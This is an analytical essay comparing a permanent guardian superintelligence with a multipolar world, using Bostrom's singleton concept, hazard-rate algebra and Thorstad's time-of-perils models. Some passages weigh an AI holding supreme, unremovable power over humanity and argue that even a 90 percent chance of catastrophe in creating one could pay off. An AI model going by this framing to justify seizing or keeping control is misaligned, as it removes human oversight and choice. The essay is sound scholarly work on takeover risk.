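# Whether a permanent guardian superintelligence would lower total existential risk compared with a multipolar world

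## What a permanent guardian and a multipolar world are

A permanent guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that would hold supreme power over human affairs indefinitely and use it to keep civilization from destroying itself. The main alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. A guardian could stop every great war and engineered plague, but if it failed, it would fail for everyone. In a multipolar world, powers can fail one at a time and recover, but they can also come into conflict with each other, and a world that avoided a fatal conflict this century would still face that risk in the next.

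Whether a guardian would lower the total risk depends on how large these dangers are, when they would occur and how much each would destroy. Answering that question requires a few precisely defined terms.

### Catastrophe, hazard and two kinds of risk

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) includes cases in which humanity survives. In one, a stable world regime blocks further technological change, and humanity never comes close to reaching its potential. In another, humanity acquires very advanced technology but splits into factions that may never reunite, and war or competition gradually destroys its potential. By this definition, a guardian that permanently stifled humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and a divided world could be one even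 if nobody ever launched a missile.

Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) draws a comparison with a single person's life, where a lifetime prison sentence, like death, is an outcome nobody recovers from. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a further reason not to equate catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will eventually die out whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early.

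Extinction is a matter of fact, but as Bostrom acknowledges, calling a surviving civilization "flawed" under this definition takes a value judgment. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about the total risk, because one regards a safe life under a machine's supervision as a success and the other regards it as the loss of humanity's potential.

The *hazard rate* is the probability of existential catastrophe in a given period, such as a century, if none has happened before it. At a hazard rate of 10 percent a century, a civilization that begins a century intact has a 90 percent chance of ending it intact. Bostrom reported in 2012 that people who had examined the matter typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 percent. He warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgment and that the most reasonable estimate might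 be substantially higher or lower. Humanity's long survival is good evidence that asteroids and supervolcanoes pose little danger in any one century. It provides almost no evidence about technologies that humanity has not yet lived through. Bostrom expects most of the danger to come from such technologies.

A *standing risk* recurs for as long as an arrangement lasts. If nobody deflects asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because it has one more year to arrive. A *one-off risk* comes from going through a change and ends when the change is complete. The usual example is switching on the first superintelligence. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, calls these "state risk" and "step risk" and credits Bostrom with the distinction.

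The entry associates standing risks with nature and one-off risks with human activity, and infers that most of the danger lies in transitions. That inference is shaky here, because the risk of war between great powers comes from human activity but recurs every year that the powers stay armed. A series of dangerous inventions would also act like a standing risk for as long as new ones kept coming, even if each posed only a one-off risk. Bostrom thinks the series would thin out, since a technologically mature civilization has fewer dangerous things left to discover. It is therefore unclear how long a divided world's risk would last, and an estimate for this century cannot simply be applied to all later ones.

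### Bostrom's singleton

A guardian is a special case of a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defines in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency's powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

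A world government would lack the first of these powers if independent space colonies or an alien civilization were within reach of Earth. A singleton on Earth that wants to remain one must therefore keep control of any settlers it sends into space, or send none.

The agency could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or stop. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no government, in the form of a moral code that enforces itself. If the code tells its followers to favor one another, then once enough people follow it and can check on each other, everyone else does better by joining, and the code may spread to everybody. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behavior worldwide, it does the job of a single agency.

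A machine singleton need not look like a ruler either. Bostrom describes one that is virtually undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives and only enforces certain background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that a singleton would have the rigidity of a large human bureaucracy and its tendency to expand, though some would. A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with their own goals, much as a liberal democracy does.

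All these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, where each party acting on its own produces a result that is bad for all. Bostrom names four that may have no solution in a world with many independent agencies at the top:

- Arms races with future weapons, which are costly even when they do not end in war and could end in extinction.
- A race to colonize space that burns up the resources of the cosmos, as a model by the economist Robin Hanson predicts where no singleton exists.
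- Extreme inequality, in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize enormous resources.
- Evolution in undesirable directions. Nothing guarantees that competition favors the traits people value, and a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

The item on inequality is odd because, as Bostrom partly concedes, a group with a decisive lead might form a singleton of its own. His argument there is for an early, fair singleton over a late, unfair one. The whole list is also qualified by the word "may". The note shows that a singleton would be able to deal with these problems, but not that treaties, deterrence or habit could never contain them. Much of the disagreement over guardians is about whether they could.

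A singleton that is able to solve a problem may not want to. Bostrom says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and the main drawback he sees is that "all the eggs are in one basket". He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human organization has long grown in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and international bodies. He expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to make a singleton easier to build, and widespread cryptography to make a centralized one harder. He thought a singleton might be perpetually stable once in place.

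### The guardian and its rivals

From here on, a *guardian* is a singleton that a superintelligence forms to protect humanity from existential catastrophe. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) describes a superintelligence as a system "more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organizations of humans". A "permanent" guardian is meant to protect humanity permanently and has the power to try, but it may not last or stay good.

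Guardians could differ greatly in how much they control. The technology writer Michael Parekh (2026) lists five visions of AI control in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, including a "Night Watchman" and a "God". The first name suggests something like Bostrom's unobtrusive enforcer. The "God", which Parekh reports as the essayist Scott Alexander's top vision, is an AI that humans ask to arrange the world as it sees fit. Both could prevent a nuclear war, but the "God" would leave much less of the future to human choice.

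Because a guardian is defined partly by its purpose, the definition also excludes some singletons that would use the same technology, such as a handful of people using obedient superintelligent systems to rule the world for their own benefit. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure combines gut estimates with a simple model and has wide ranges, so it is a considered guess. The risk matters to anyone who wants a guardian, because a project that starts out protective may end up in such hands. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about proposals for an American monopoly on superintelligence, which could guard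 against foreign tyranny and still empower dictators at home.

The term "multipolar" comes from international relations, where scholars call a system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or more than two centers of power. Some writers use "multipolar" for any system that is not unipolar (EA Forum, 2021). This looser sense is more useful here, because two rivals that cannot overrule each other already lack a common enforcer. In AI debates, the term commonly refers to a scenario in which no single AI or agent takes over the world (LessWrong, *Multipolar Scenarios*).

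Today's order of states is multipolar in this sense, but a future multipolar world could be very different. Its powers could be states, companies or AI systems that answer to nobody, and many of them could be superintelligent. There might be three or four large powers monitoring one another, or a huge population of AIs trading and competing in something like a market. Evidence about how today's states avoid disaster applies only partly to such a world, because superintelligent rivals might bargain better than governments do and might also invent weapons faster.

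The number of powers in a world is different from the number of minds, though the two are easy to confuse. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) disputes the old picture of a "single, titanic mind" and predicts that the next leap in intelligence will be plural and social, following the pattern of writing, law and bureaucracy. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) criticizes the field for planning for one decisive system and neglecting teams and institutions of AI agents. Both papers may be right about how capable AI will be built, but that would not settle who is in charge. A million cooperating agents form a singleton if they are under one final authority, and two machines do not if neither can overrule the other.

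The same confusion weakens a popular argument from history. In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) contrasts a "Singleton" future, whose safety depends on one impeccably designed AI, with a "Plural" one, whose safety comes from billions of people having powerful AI and checking one another. He prefers the plural future because plural societies have proved resilient and have done most for freedom and well-being, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is different. But the plural societies he admires mostly have a state that can enforce the law on everybody. Their success shows the value of variety and competition, which Bostrom thinks a singleton could contain, but it is weaker evidence about a world with no common enforcer. In an interview he republished as *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says he would reconsider if he came to believe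 that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk".

### Why the question is live in 2026

By late 2026 the people building AI were openly arguing about whether one system would end up controlling everything, a view nicknamed "AI monotheism", or many systems of roughly equal strength would keep a lasting balance, nicknamed "AI polytheism". The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI laboratory who considers rule by a hopefully benevolent AI a poor outcome but "much better" than everybody dying, the outcome he fears most. She found that view common in San Francisco, though she had lived there for only three weeks. Alexander, in Parekh's account, separates "successionism", the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers even at their expense, from "handoverism", the belief that putting well-behaved AIs in control may best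 serve human interests. A handover could leave several AIs in charge, and a guardian is the extreme case. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly rejected the idea that November, writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, also dislikes handover but complains that its opponents have no better plan. The only one he knows of is not to build superintelligence. On the definitions above, a world that followed this plan would still be multipolar, unless whoever enforced it became powerful enough to count as a singleton.

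### The four inputs

The comparison has four inputs. One is the *risk without a guardian*, which is the hazard rate of a divided world in each century. It includes the dangers of any new technology that the world's members might develop and that nobody has the authority to stop everywhere.

That has to be weighed against the *risk of creating the guardian*, a one-off risk that includes more than the chance that the machine has the wrong aims. Bostrom cautions that trying to create a singleton by force against an opponent with real power could be harmful and dangerous, and that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too. The attempt can therefore raise existential risk in the divided world where it takes place, even if it never produces a guardian.

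The *risk of later failure* is the risk that an established guardian breaks down, drifts from its purpose or falls under somebody's control. This risk lasts as long as the guardian rules. The long-run comparison would be easy if the guardian were perfectly safe once established. If it has even a small hazard rate, that rate must be far enough below the multipolar world's to offset the danger of creating the guardian.

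The last input is *severity*, meaning how bad each failure would be. Bostrom's "maxipok" rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Adding up risk this way treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad. Bostrom acknowledges that they are not, since one catastrophe could be preferable to another that it prevents. A guardian might therefore lower the total probability of existential catastrophe and still be the worse choice, if the catastrophes that remained possible under it were bad enough.

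## How the two kinds of risk add up over time

Three of the four inputs are probabilities, and a little algebra combines them. Severity, the fourth, stays out of it for now.

### The break-even time

Let *m* be the multipolar world's hazard rate per century, *g* the guardian's, and *e* the extra one-off risk of creating the guardian. A multipolar world that builds superintelligence also runs a risk in doing so, and *e* covers only what the attempt to install a guardian adds to that risk. If rivals racing each other would build the technology more recklessly than a single project would, *e* could be negative. Most people who worry about guardians assume it is positive and large.

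A civilization survives *T* centuries only by surviving each of them in turn, so the chances multiply:

Multipolar world: (1 − m)^T

Guardian: (1 − e) × (1 − g)^T

The guardian starts behind, because of *e*, and catches up if *g* is smaller than *m*. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives the moment when it draws level, which is the *break-even time*:

T = ln(1 − e) / [ln(1 − m) − ln(1 − g)]

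When all the rates are small, this is roughly e / (m − g), the one-time risk of creating the guardian divided by the risk it removes each century.

Suppose that creating the guardian adds a 10 percent risk, that the guardian's own hazard rate is 0.1 percent a century, and that the divided world's is 1 percent. The formula gives a break-even time of −0.1054 / −0.00905, or about 12 centuries. If the divided world's hazard rate is instead 20 percent, the top of the range that Bostrom reported for the present century, the same guardian breaks even in about 47 years. The table keeps the guardian's hazard rate at 0.1 percent and varies the other two inputs.

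| Extra risk of creating the guardian | Divided world at 0.2% a century | Divided world at 1% a century | Divided world at 20% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 centuries | 1.1 centuries | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 105 centuries | 12 centuries | 47 years |
| 50% | 692 centuries | 77 centuries | 3.1 centuries |

Two people who agree on the risk of creating a guardian can therefore differ by a factor of more than 200 on how long the guardian would take to offset that risk, only because one puts the divided world's risk at 0.2 percent and the other at 20 percent. If *g*, the guardian's ongoing risk, is as high as *m*, the divided world's risk, the guardian never offsets the risk of creating it, however small that risk was.

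The break-even time compares only the chances that humanity is alive on one particular date, which slightly favors the guardian. In the 12-century case, humanity has a 99 percent chance of surviving the first century without a guardian and a 90 percent chance with one. If we value every century that humanity survives, the guardian must also make up for those early losses, which takes about 23 centuries. After 100 centuries, humanity has an 81 percent chance of still existing with a guardian and a 37 percent chance without one.

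It also matters whether a rate is per year or per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of extinction at 0.1 percent a *year*. Compounded, that leaves about a 90 percent chance of surviving one century and a 99.3 percent chance of extinction within 5,000 years. The guardian in the example has a rate of 0.1 percent a *century*, which is about a hundred times safer. The formula leaves open whether any machine or institution could keep *g* that low for that long.

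### What a constant hazard rate implies

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, worked out what follows if the hazard rate never changes. He used a model that he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r*, and every catastrophe is extinction. The expected value of the future is then

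V = v × (1 − r) / r

The whole future is worth four times as much as one century if the risk is 20 percent a century, and nearly a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Thorstad argued against the belief that reducing existential risk is astronomically valuable because the risk is so high. In this model, cutting the present century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v*, whatever the initial risk, so halving a 20 percent risk is worth as much as halving a 2 percent risk. Halving the 20 percent risk saves more lives this century, but humanity still faces a 20 percent risk in each later century, so its expected future is shorter.

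A guardian is meant to lower risk in every century, and Thorstad considers that kind of intervention too. Cutting the risk by a fraction *f* in all centuries is worth f / (1 − f) × v / r, where v is the value of a century and r is the starting risk per century. If the starting risk is 20 percent, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. He regards both as modest compared with the claims he is criticizing. He also doubts that people today can do much about risk in the distant future, and asks whether institutions founded now would still have descendants in millions of years.

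A permanent guardian is a proposal to do that. Thorstad says in a note that he will not address the argument that AI could end the danger by putting civilization under a single entity able to manage existential risks, because it raises questions too difficult to cover in a paper. His model can still be applied to the guardian. Multiplying the value of the guardian's future by its chance of a successful start gives v × (1 − e) × (1 − g) / g, which is greater than the value of the divided world's future whenever *e* is less than roughly 1 − g/m.

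The acceptable risk in creating a guardian can be very high. If the hazard rate is 1 percent per century in the divided world and 0.1 percent under the guardian, it is worth creating the guardian even if the attempt has a 90 percent chance of destroying humanity. This is because a 10 percent chance of surviving for about a thousand centuries is worth about as much as the hundred centuries humanity could expect without the guardian. If the value of each century also rises linearly, Thorstad's formula becomes v × (1 − r) / r², and the acceptable risk rises to 99 percent.

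Few people would take such a bet. Some would object to the ethics, since it trades nearly everyone alive for people who may exist in 50,000 years. The calculation is also fragile, because nearly all of the gain comes from very distant centuries and so depends on the risk staying at 1 percent in the divided world, and 0.1 percent under the guardian, for hundreds of centuries. The break-even time requires weaker assumptions, because anyone can compare it with how far ahead they are willing to make claims.

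That stretch may be short for another reason. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that estimates of the future population usually multiply the number of people a planet or galaxy could hold by the time available, and ignore how populations behave. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and no more than 20 to 30 billion people are ever born from now on, even with no existential risk. On that projection, most of the people who will ever live have already been born, and most of the rest would be born within a few centuries. A guardian that took 12 centuries to break even would do so when hardly anyone was left to benefit.

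This projection extends present birth rates very far ahead and leaves out digital minds, and Thorstad presents it as uncertain. At the opposite extreme, humanity spreads through space. In a model by Christian Tarsney, where settlers expand in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, a project to prevent extinction beats ordinary charity as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3 percent a century. Thorstad slowed the expansion, giving each settled planet a thousand years to fill up before it sends out ships, and the threshold fell to about 0.15 percent. A divided world with a risk of 1 percent a century is below Tarsney's threshold but above Thorstad's, while a guardian with a risk of 0.1 percent is below both. The faster value grows, the more a low hazard rate is worth, but how fast it would grow is guesswork.

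### Whether the danger passes by itself

Assuming that *m* stays constant distorts the comparison more than any other assumption. Suppose the divided world runs a 1 percent risk per century for five centuries, and the risk then drops to 0.001 percent per century without any guardian. The total risk over the first five centuries is 4.9 percent, and it stays under 5 percent for another 10,000 years. A guardian that adds a 10 percent risk at its creation and 0.1 percent per century afterward never has the lower total, because after the fifth century its risk per century is a hundred times the divided world's. Even a guardian with no risk after its creation would need about 550,000 years to match the divided world's total.

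If creating the guardian carries only a 1 percent existential risk, total risk is lower with the guardian than in a multipolar world from shortly after the first century until about 4,000 years in. After that, the guardian's own standing risk makes the total higher. In that case humanity would do best with a guardian that stepped down.

A guardian is worth creating only if the total future risk without one exceeds the risk of creating it. That total depends much more on how long the current hazard rate lasts than on how high it is.

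The *time of perils* hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall permanently to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many planets go through such a phase, in which some civilizations learn to limit their own technology and others perish. *Charting the precipice*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organization that studies how to set charitable priorities, calls it an important hypothesis among people concerned with existential risk.

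Thorstad added the hypothesis to his model by letting the risk stay at *r* for *N* centuries and then fall to a lower rate *q*:

V = v × (1 − r)/r × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + v × (1 − q)/q × (1 − r)^N

The first part is the value of the dangerous centuries. The second is the value of a safe future multiplied by the chance of reaching it, and it shrinks quickly as the dangerous period grows longer. At a 20 percent risk per century, humanity has a 64 percent chance of surviving two dangerous centuries, an 11 percent chance of surviving ten, and about one chance in 70,000 of surviving fifty.

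Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. If the danger lasts two centuries, the cut is worth 16 centuries of human life if the risk then falls to 0.1 percent, and 160 if it falls to 0.01 percent. The paper's text gives 160 for the 0.1 percent case, but its table and formula give 16. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth a tenth of a century, whatever comes afterwards. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), the later version of the paper, argues that a person facing a 20 percent chance of dying every day should do almost anything to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but might as well enjoy the time left if it lasts a year.

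A long period of high existential risk strengthens the case for a permanent guardian, provided that the guardian really would lower the risk permanently. Someone who faced serious danger every day for a year would pay almost any price for a treatment that removed it altogether. Small, temporary reductions in risk are pointless over such a period because the danger returns when they end.

### Thorstad's doubts and Shulman's reasons

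Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported. Pessimists say that risk is high because humanity has invented powerful technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful, so by the same reasoning, risk should rise. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain what would lower it, and Thorstad examines three possible mechanisms.

Ord hopes that risk will fall as humanity grows wiser and civilization as a whole acquires virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would happen or why it would cut risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. He estimates that if a country with 5 percent of the world's people joined all the others in a single actor, that actor would care about twenty times as many people as the country did, and preventing extinction would be at most twenty times as important to it.

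That calculation covers only motive, but a singleton would also change what can be enforced. A country that cares deeply about extinction still cannot shut down a laboratory in another country, whereas a world authority could. The twentyfold limit is therefore a fair answer to people who expect unity to make humanity more conscientious, but it is little help in estimating how far enforcement could reduce the risk.

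Growing wealth could also lower risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they shift labor and research into safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the dangers pessimists worry about most, engineered pandemics and AI, grow with technology more than with consumption. He also argues that safety research can itself be dangerous, since a technology for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also steer one towards it. His last objection is that the model assumes society divides its resources in the best possible way, whereas each country would rather leave the expense of global safety to others.

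This last objection applies only to a divided world, where each actor is tempted to let others pay for safety. A singleton would pay the whole cost of safety and receive the whole benefit, so Aschenbrenner's model might describe a world under a guardian better than a multipolar one. Although Thorstad does not draw this implication, his argument that risk will not fall by itself gives some reason to think it might fall under a guardian. But a guardian also brings dangers that the model leaves out.

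Space settlement is the remaining mechanism. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at about one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risk. A superintelligence that had conquered Earth would be very unlikely to leave a colony on Mars alone. Settlements many light-years apart would be much better protected, but humanity is millennia from building them.

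The researcher Carl Shulman thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. EA Forum's *Time of perils* reproduces his seven reasons, which he gave in a comment in September 2022:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization will defeat biological threats.
- Advanced technology will let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter.
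- Local production will allow industry to regrow after a disruption.
- Space colonies will make humanity robust against local disasters.
- Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend, will block threats from misaligned AI.
- Advanced technology will allow stable policies, such as AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

Thorstad's arguments weaken some of these. Natural disasters were never much of the risk, and his objection to space colonies applies here unchanged. The case for defenses against disease is stronger, because every country can adopt them without anyone's permission and they make an attack less dangerous whoever launches it, though they have to work against pathogens that a superintelligence might design. Protection from nuclear winter would make extinction by nuclear war much less likely, even if it did not prevent the war.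 Local production could reduce or increase the risk, since a workshop that can rebuild an industry from scratch may also be able to build weapons in secret.

The two reasons about AI matter most, and Thorstad deliberately left that route aside. Aligned AI could hold off misaligned AI in a divided world, as long as defenders stay ahead of attackers and the powers that own the aligned systems do not use them against one another. Shulman's last reason is AI police. If several powers set up an enforcer that none of them can overrule, and it lasts for billions of years, they have created something very close to a guardian, even if its mandate covers only weapons. So although AI police are a reason to expect a safe world, they give little support for expecting a multipolar world to be safe.

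Neither Shulman nor Thorstad settles whether existential risk will fall close to zero. Shulman assigns no probabilities to the mechanisms he lists, and most of them do not exist yet, so "approaches zero" is a strong claim. Thorstad shows that the arguments he examined are inconclusive, but he does not show that risk will stay high.

Thorstad was asking whether risk will fall far enough to make the future astronomically valuable, which requires a drop to a very low level. A much weaker condition is enough to make a guardian not worth creating, if creating it carries a 10 percent existential risk. If the divided world's risk is 1 percent a century, any large and lasting fall within the next ten centuries is enough. If it is 20 percent a century, the fall has to come within about fifty years. A fall after Shulman's "few centuries" would make a guardian pointless in the first world but come too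 late to do so in the second.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Nobody knows whether the divided world's hazard rate is nearer 0.1 percent or 10 percent per century. Suppose that both are equally likely and that the true rate stays constant. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 45 percent, the average of the survival chances under the two rates. Putting the average rate, 5.05 percent, into the formula instead gives about 0.6 percent, which is far too low.

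The right method is to calculate the chance of survival in each case and then average the results. A world with a 0.1 percent risk per century has a 90 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries, and a world with a 10 percent risk has almost none. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall chance is about 45 percent. The shortcut of applying the average risk to every century gives a figure about 80 times too low, because it ignores that the risk level, though unknown, is the same in every century.

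By the same reasoning, the expected hazard rate falls over time even though no world becomes safer. A civilization that has survived ten centuries is more likely to be in the safer kind of world, so its expected risk for the next century has dropped from 5.05 percent to about 2.7 percent. After fifty centuries it is about 0.15 percent. This looks like a time of perils, but the risk falls because most civilizations in dangerous worlds have died, not because the survivors have grown wiser.

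A constant average rate therefore overstates the case for a guardian. In the running example, the world with a guardian has an 81 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries. The multipolar world's chance is 0.6 percent if we use the average rate, but 45 percent if we average its survival chances under the two possible rates. The guardian's lead comes entirely from the case where the multipolar world's true rate is 10 percent per century. In that case, the guardian's lower risk offsets the initial 10 percent risk of creating it in about a century. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the guardian is no safer than the world it replaced, and humanity has taken the initial risk without any benefit.

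It might therefore be better to learn the true rate before creating a guardian. If humanity could learn it by waiting a century, and then created a guardian only if the world turned out to be dangerous, its chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 82 percent, almost the same as if it had created one immediately. But surviving a century would raise the probability that the world is the safer one only from 50 to 53 percent, so the knowledge would have to come from elsewhere, such as studying the technologies themselves. Waiting looks better if guardians also become safer to create during that century, and worse if rivals use the time to build something dangerous.

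The same calculation applies to the disagreement about the time of perils. Suppose the divided world either faces a 1 percent risk per century forever, or faces it for five centuries and is then nearly safe, as in the earlier example. Over 100 centuries, the guardian is the better choice for anyone who thinks permanent danger is more than about 23 percent likely. Over 1,000 centuries, the threshold rises to about 65 percent, because the guardian's own small risk compounds for ten times as long. Someone unsure about the time of perils could therefore favor a guardian for the next 10,000 years but oppose one for the next 100,000.

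By the same logic, uncertainty about the guardian's own hazard rate raises its expected chance of survival. If its rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 percent per century, its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries after a successful start is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent for a constant rate of 0.1 percent. Averaging is misleading for this continuing risk but works for the one-off risk of creating a guardian. An even chance that *e* is zero or 20 percent is equivalent to a certain 10 percent, since humanity runs that risk only once. However, the inputs may be linked, in which case even the one-off risk can't be averaged separately. If superintelligence is very hard to control, a guardian will be more dangerous to create and perhaps more likely to fail later, but the divided world it was meant to replace will also be more dangerous.

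### Centuries or inventions

Measuring risk by the century, as above, suits a standing risk like nuclear war better than the risk from a new invention. Suppose one dangerous technology is still to come, that it carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe when it arrives, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten centuries. Seen from today, the risk is 2 percent in each of those centuries. Humanity has an 80 percent chance of lasting 100 centuries, because the danger ends once the technology has arrived and humanity has survived it. Treating 2 percent as a permanent hazard rate would wrongly put that chance at 13 percent.

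An alternative is to count inventions. If each dangerous invention carries a risk *p*, if there are *K* of them in the next *T* centuries, and if a standing risk *s* runs alongside them, the divided world survives with probability

(1 − p)^K × (1 − s)^T

The time a guardian needs to offset the risk of creating it can then be measured in inventions as well as years. Suppose that each new dangerous technology carries a 5 percent existential risk in a divided world and 0.5 percent under a guardian, and that standing risks are negligible. If creating the guardian carries a 10 percent risk, it lowers total risk only from the third invention onward. If only one or two such inventions remain, humanity should not build the guardian, however long the future lasts.

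The number of dangerous discoveries left, *K*, is one of the most important unknowns in the comparison. Bostrom expects a mature civilization to run out of dangerous things to discover, which would make *K* finite and perhaps small. Nielsen (2024), a researcher at the Astera Institute, regards the problem as "a fundamental recurring challenge" that extends well beyond superintelligence to other technologies, including genetic engineering, nanotechnology, geoengineering and brain-computer interfaces. If he is right, humanity would still face many more such tests after surviving the arrival of AI. A guardian cannot exist until someone has built superintelligence, so it can make up for the risk it adds only by reducing the risks that come later.

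Some inventions belong on both sides of the formula. Nuclear weapons brought a new danger when they arrived and have remained dangerous ever since, which a count of inventions would miss. The same could happen with engineered pathogens if a cheap method of making them became common knowledge. Measuring risk by the century has a different problem, because it doesn't account for the speed of invention. If AI systems produced a century's worth of inventions in a decade, the risk per invention might stay the same, or rise because people had less time to prepare, while the risk per century would jump. A guardian would then reach its third invention, and its break-even point, many years sooner, but the dangers it was supposed to prevent would also arrive sooner.

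## Technologies that could devastate a world without global enforcement

The danger of a divided world depends on what people have yet to invent and what they would do with it if nobody could stop them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), a widely cited paper, argued that such a world might find some future invention almost impossible to survive.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn mostly white balls and some gray ones, and Bostrom attributes the lack of black ones to luck, since people have not been especially careful about what they invent.

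To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom changes one fact in the history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one.

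In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stay quiet, he would have had to explain the danger, and each explanation would have spread it further. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the expelled students would have tried to guess why, and scientists abroad would have found the method themselves. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments that had lost a few cities might have confiscated glass and batteries, searched homes constantly and executed people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can put a bomb together, and the danger returns once the survivors relearn how to make glass and electricity.

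Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, explains why the difficulty of making nuclear bombs is not very reassuring. Energy is no obstacle, because the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000. Humanity is protected by the scarcity of the right materials, a fact of physics that nobody chose. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Its inhabitants would never have seen fire and would think it impossible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread through the sand and consumed everything in its path. A civilization could therefore live in a vulnerable world for a very long time without suspecting it.

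### What the hypothesis claims

According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough away from what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
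- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

A multipolar world has weak global governance almost by definition, but it could still have strong policing, because each power could watch its own population as closely as it liked.

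Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. That share of deaths is more than double the combined share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu, and world GDP fell by 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Billions of people would still survive a catastrophe at this threshold. Bostrom set it below extinction because he was asking what might justify drastic surveillance or a world government, and the destruction of whole regions might be enough. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe, but his argument does not use it.

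A comparison with a guardian needs the stricter version, because the divided world's hazard rate, *m*, counts only existential catastrophes. If the chance of devastation is 20 percent a century and one devastation in twenty leads to extinction or permanent collapse, *m* is about 1 percent a century. Using the 20 percent instead would greatly overstate a guardian's value. The share of devastations that prove existential could be higher, since the survivors would still know how to make the weapon. If every recovery ended in another devastation, humanity would lose its potential even if it never went extinct.

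### Four kinds of vulnerability

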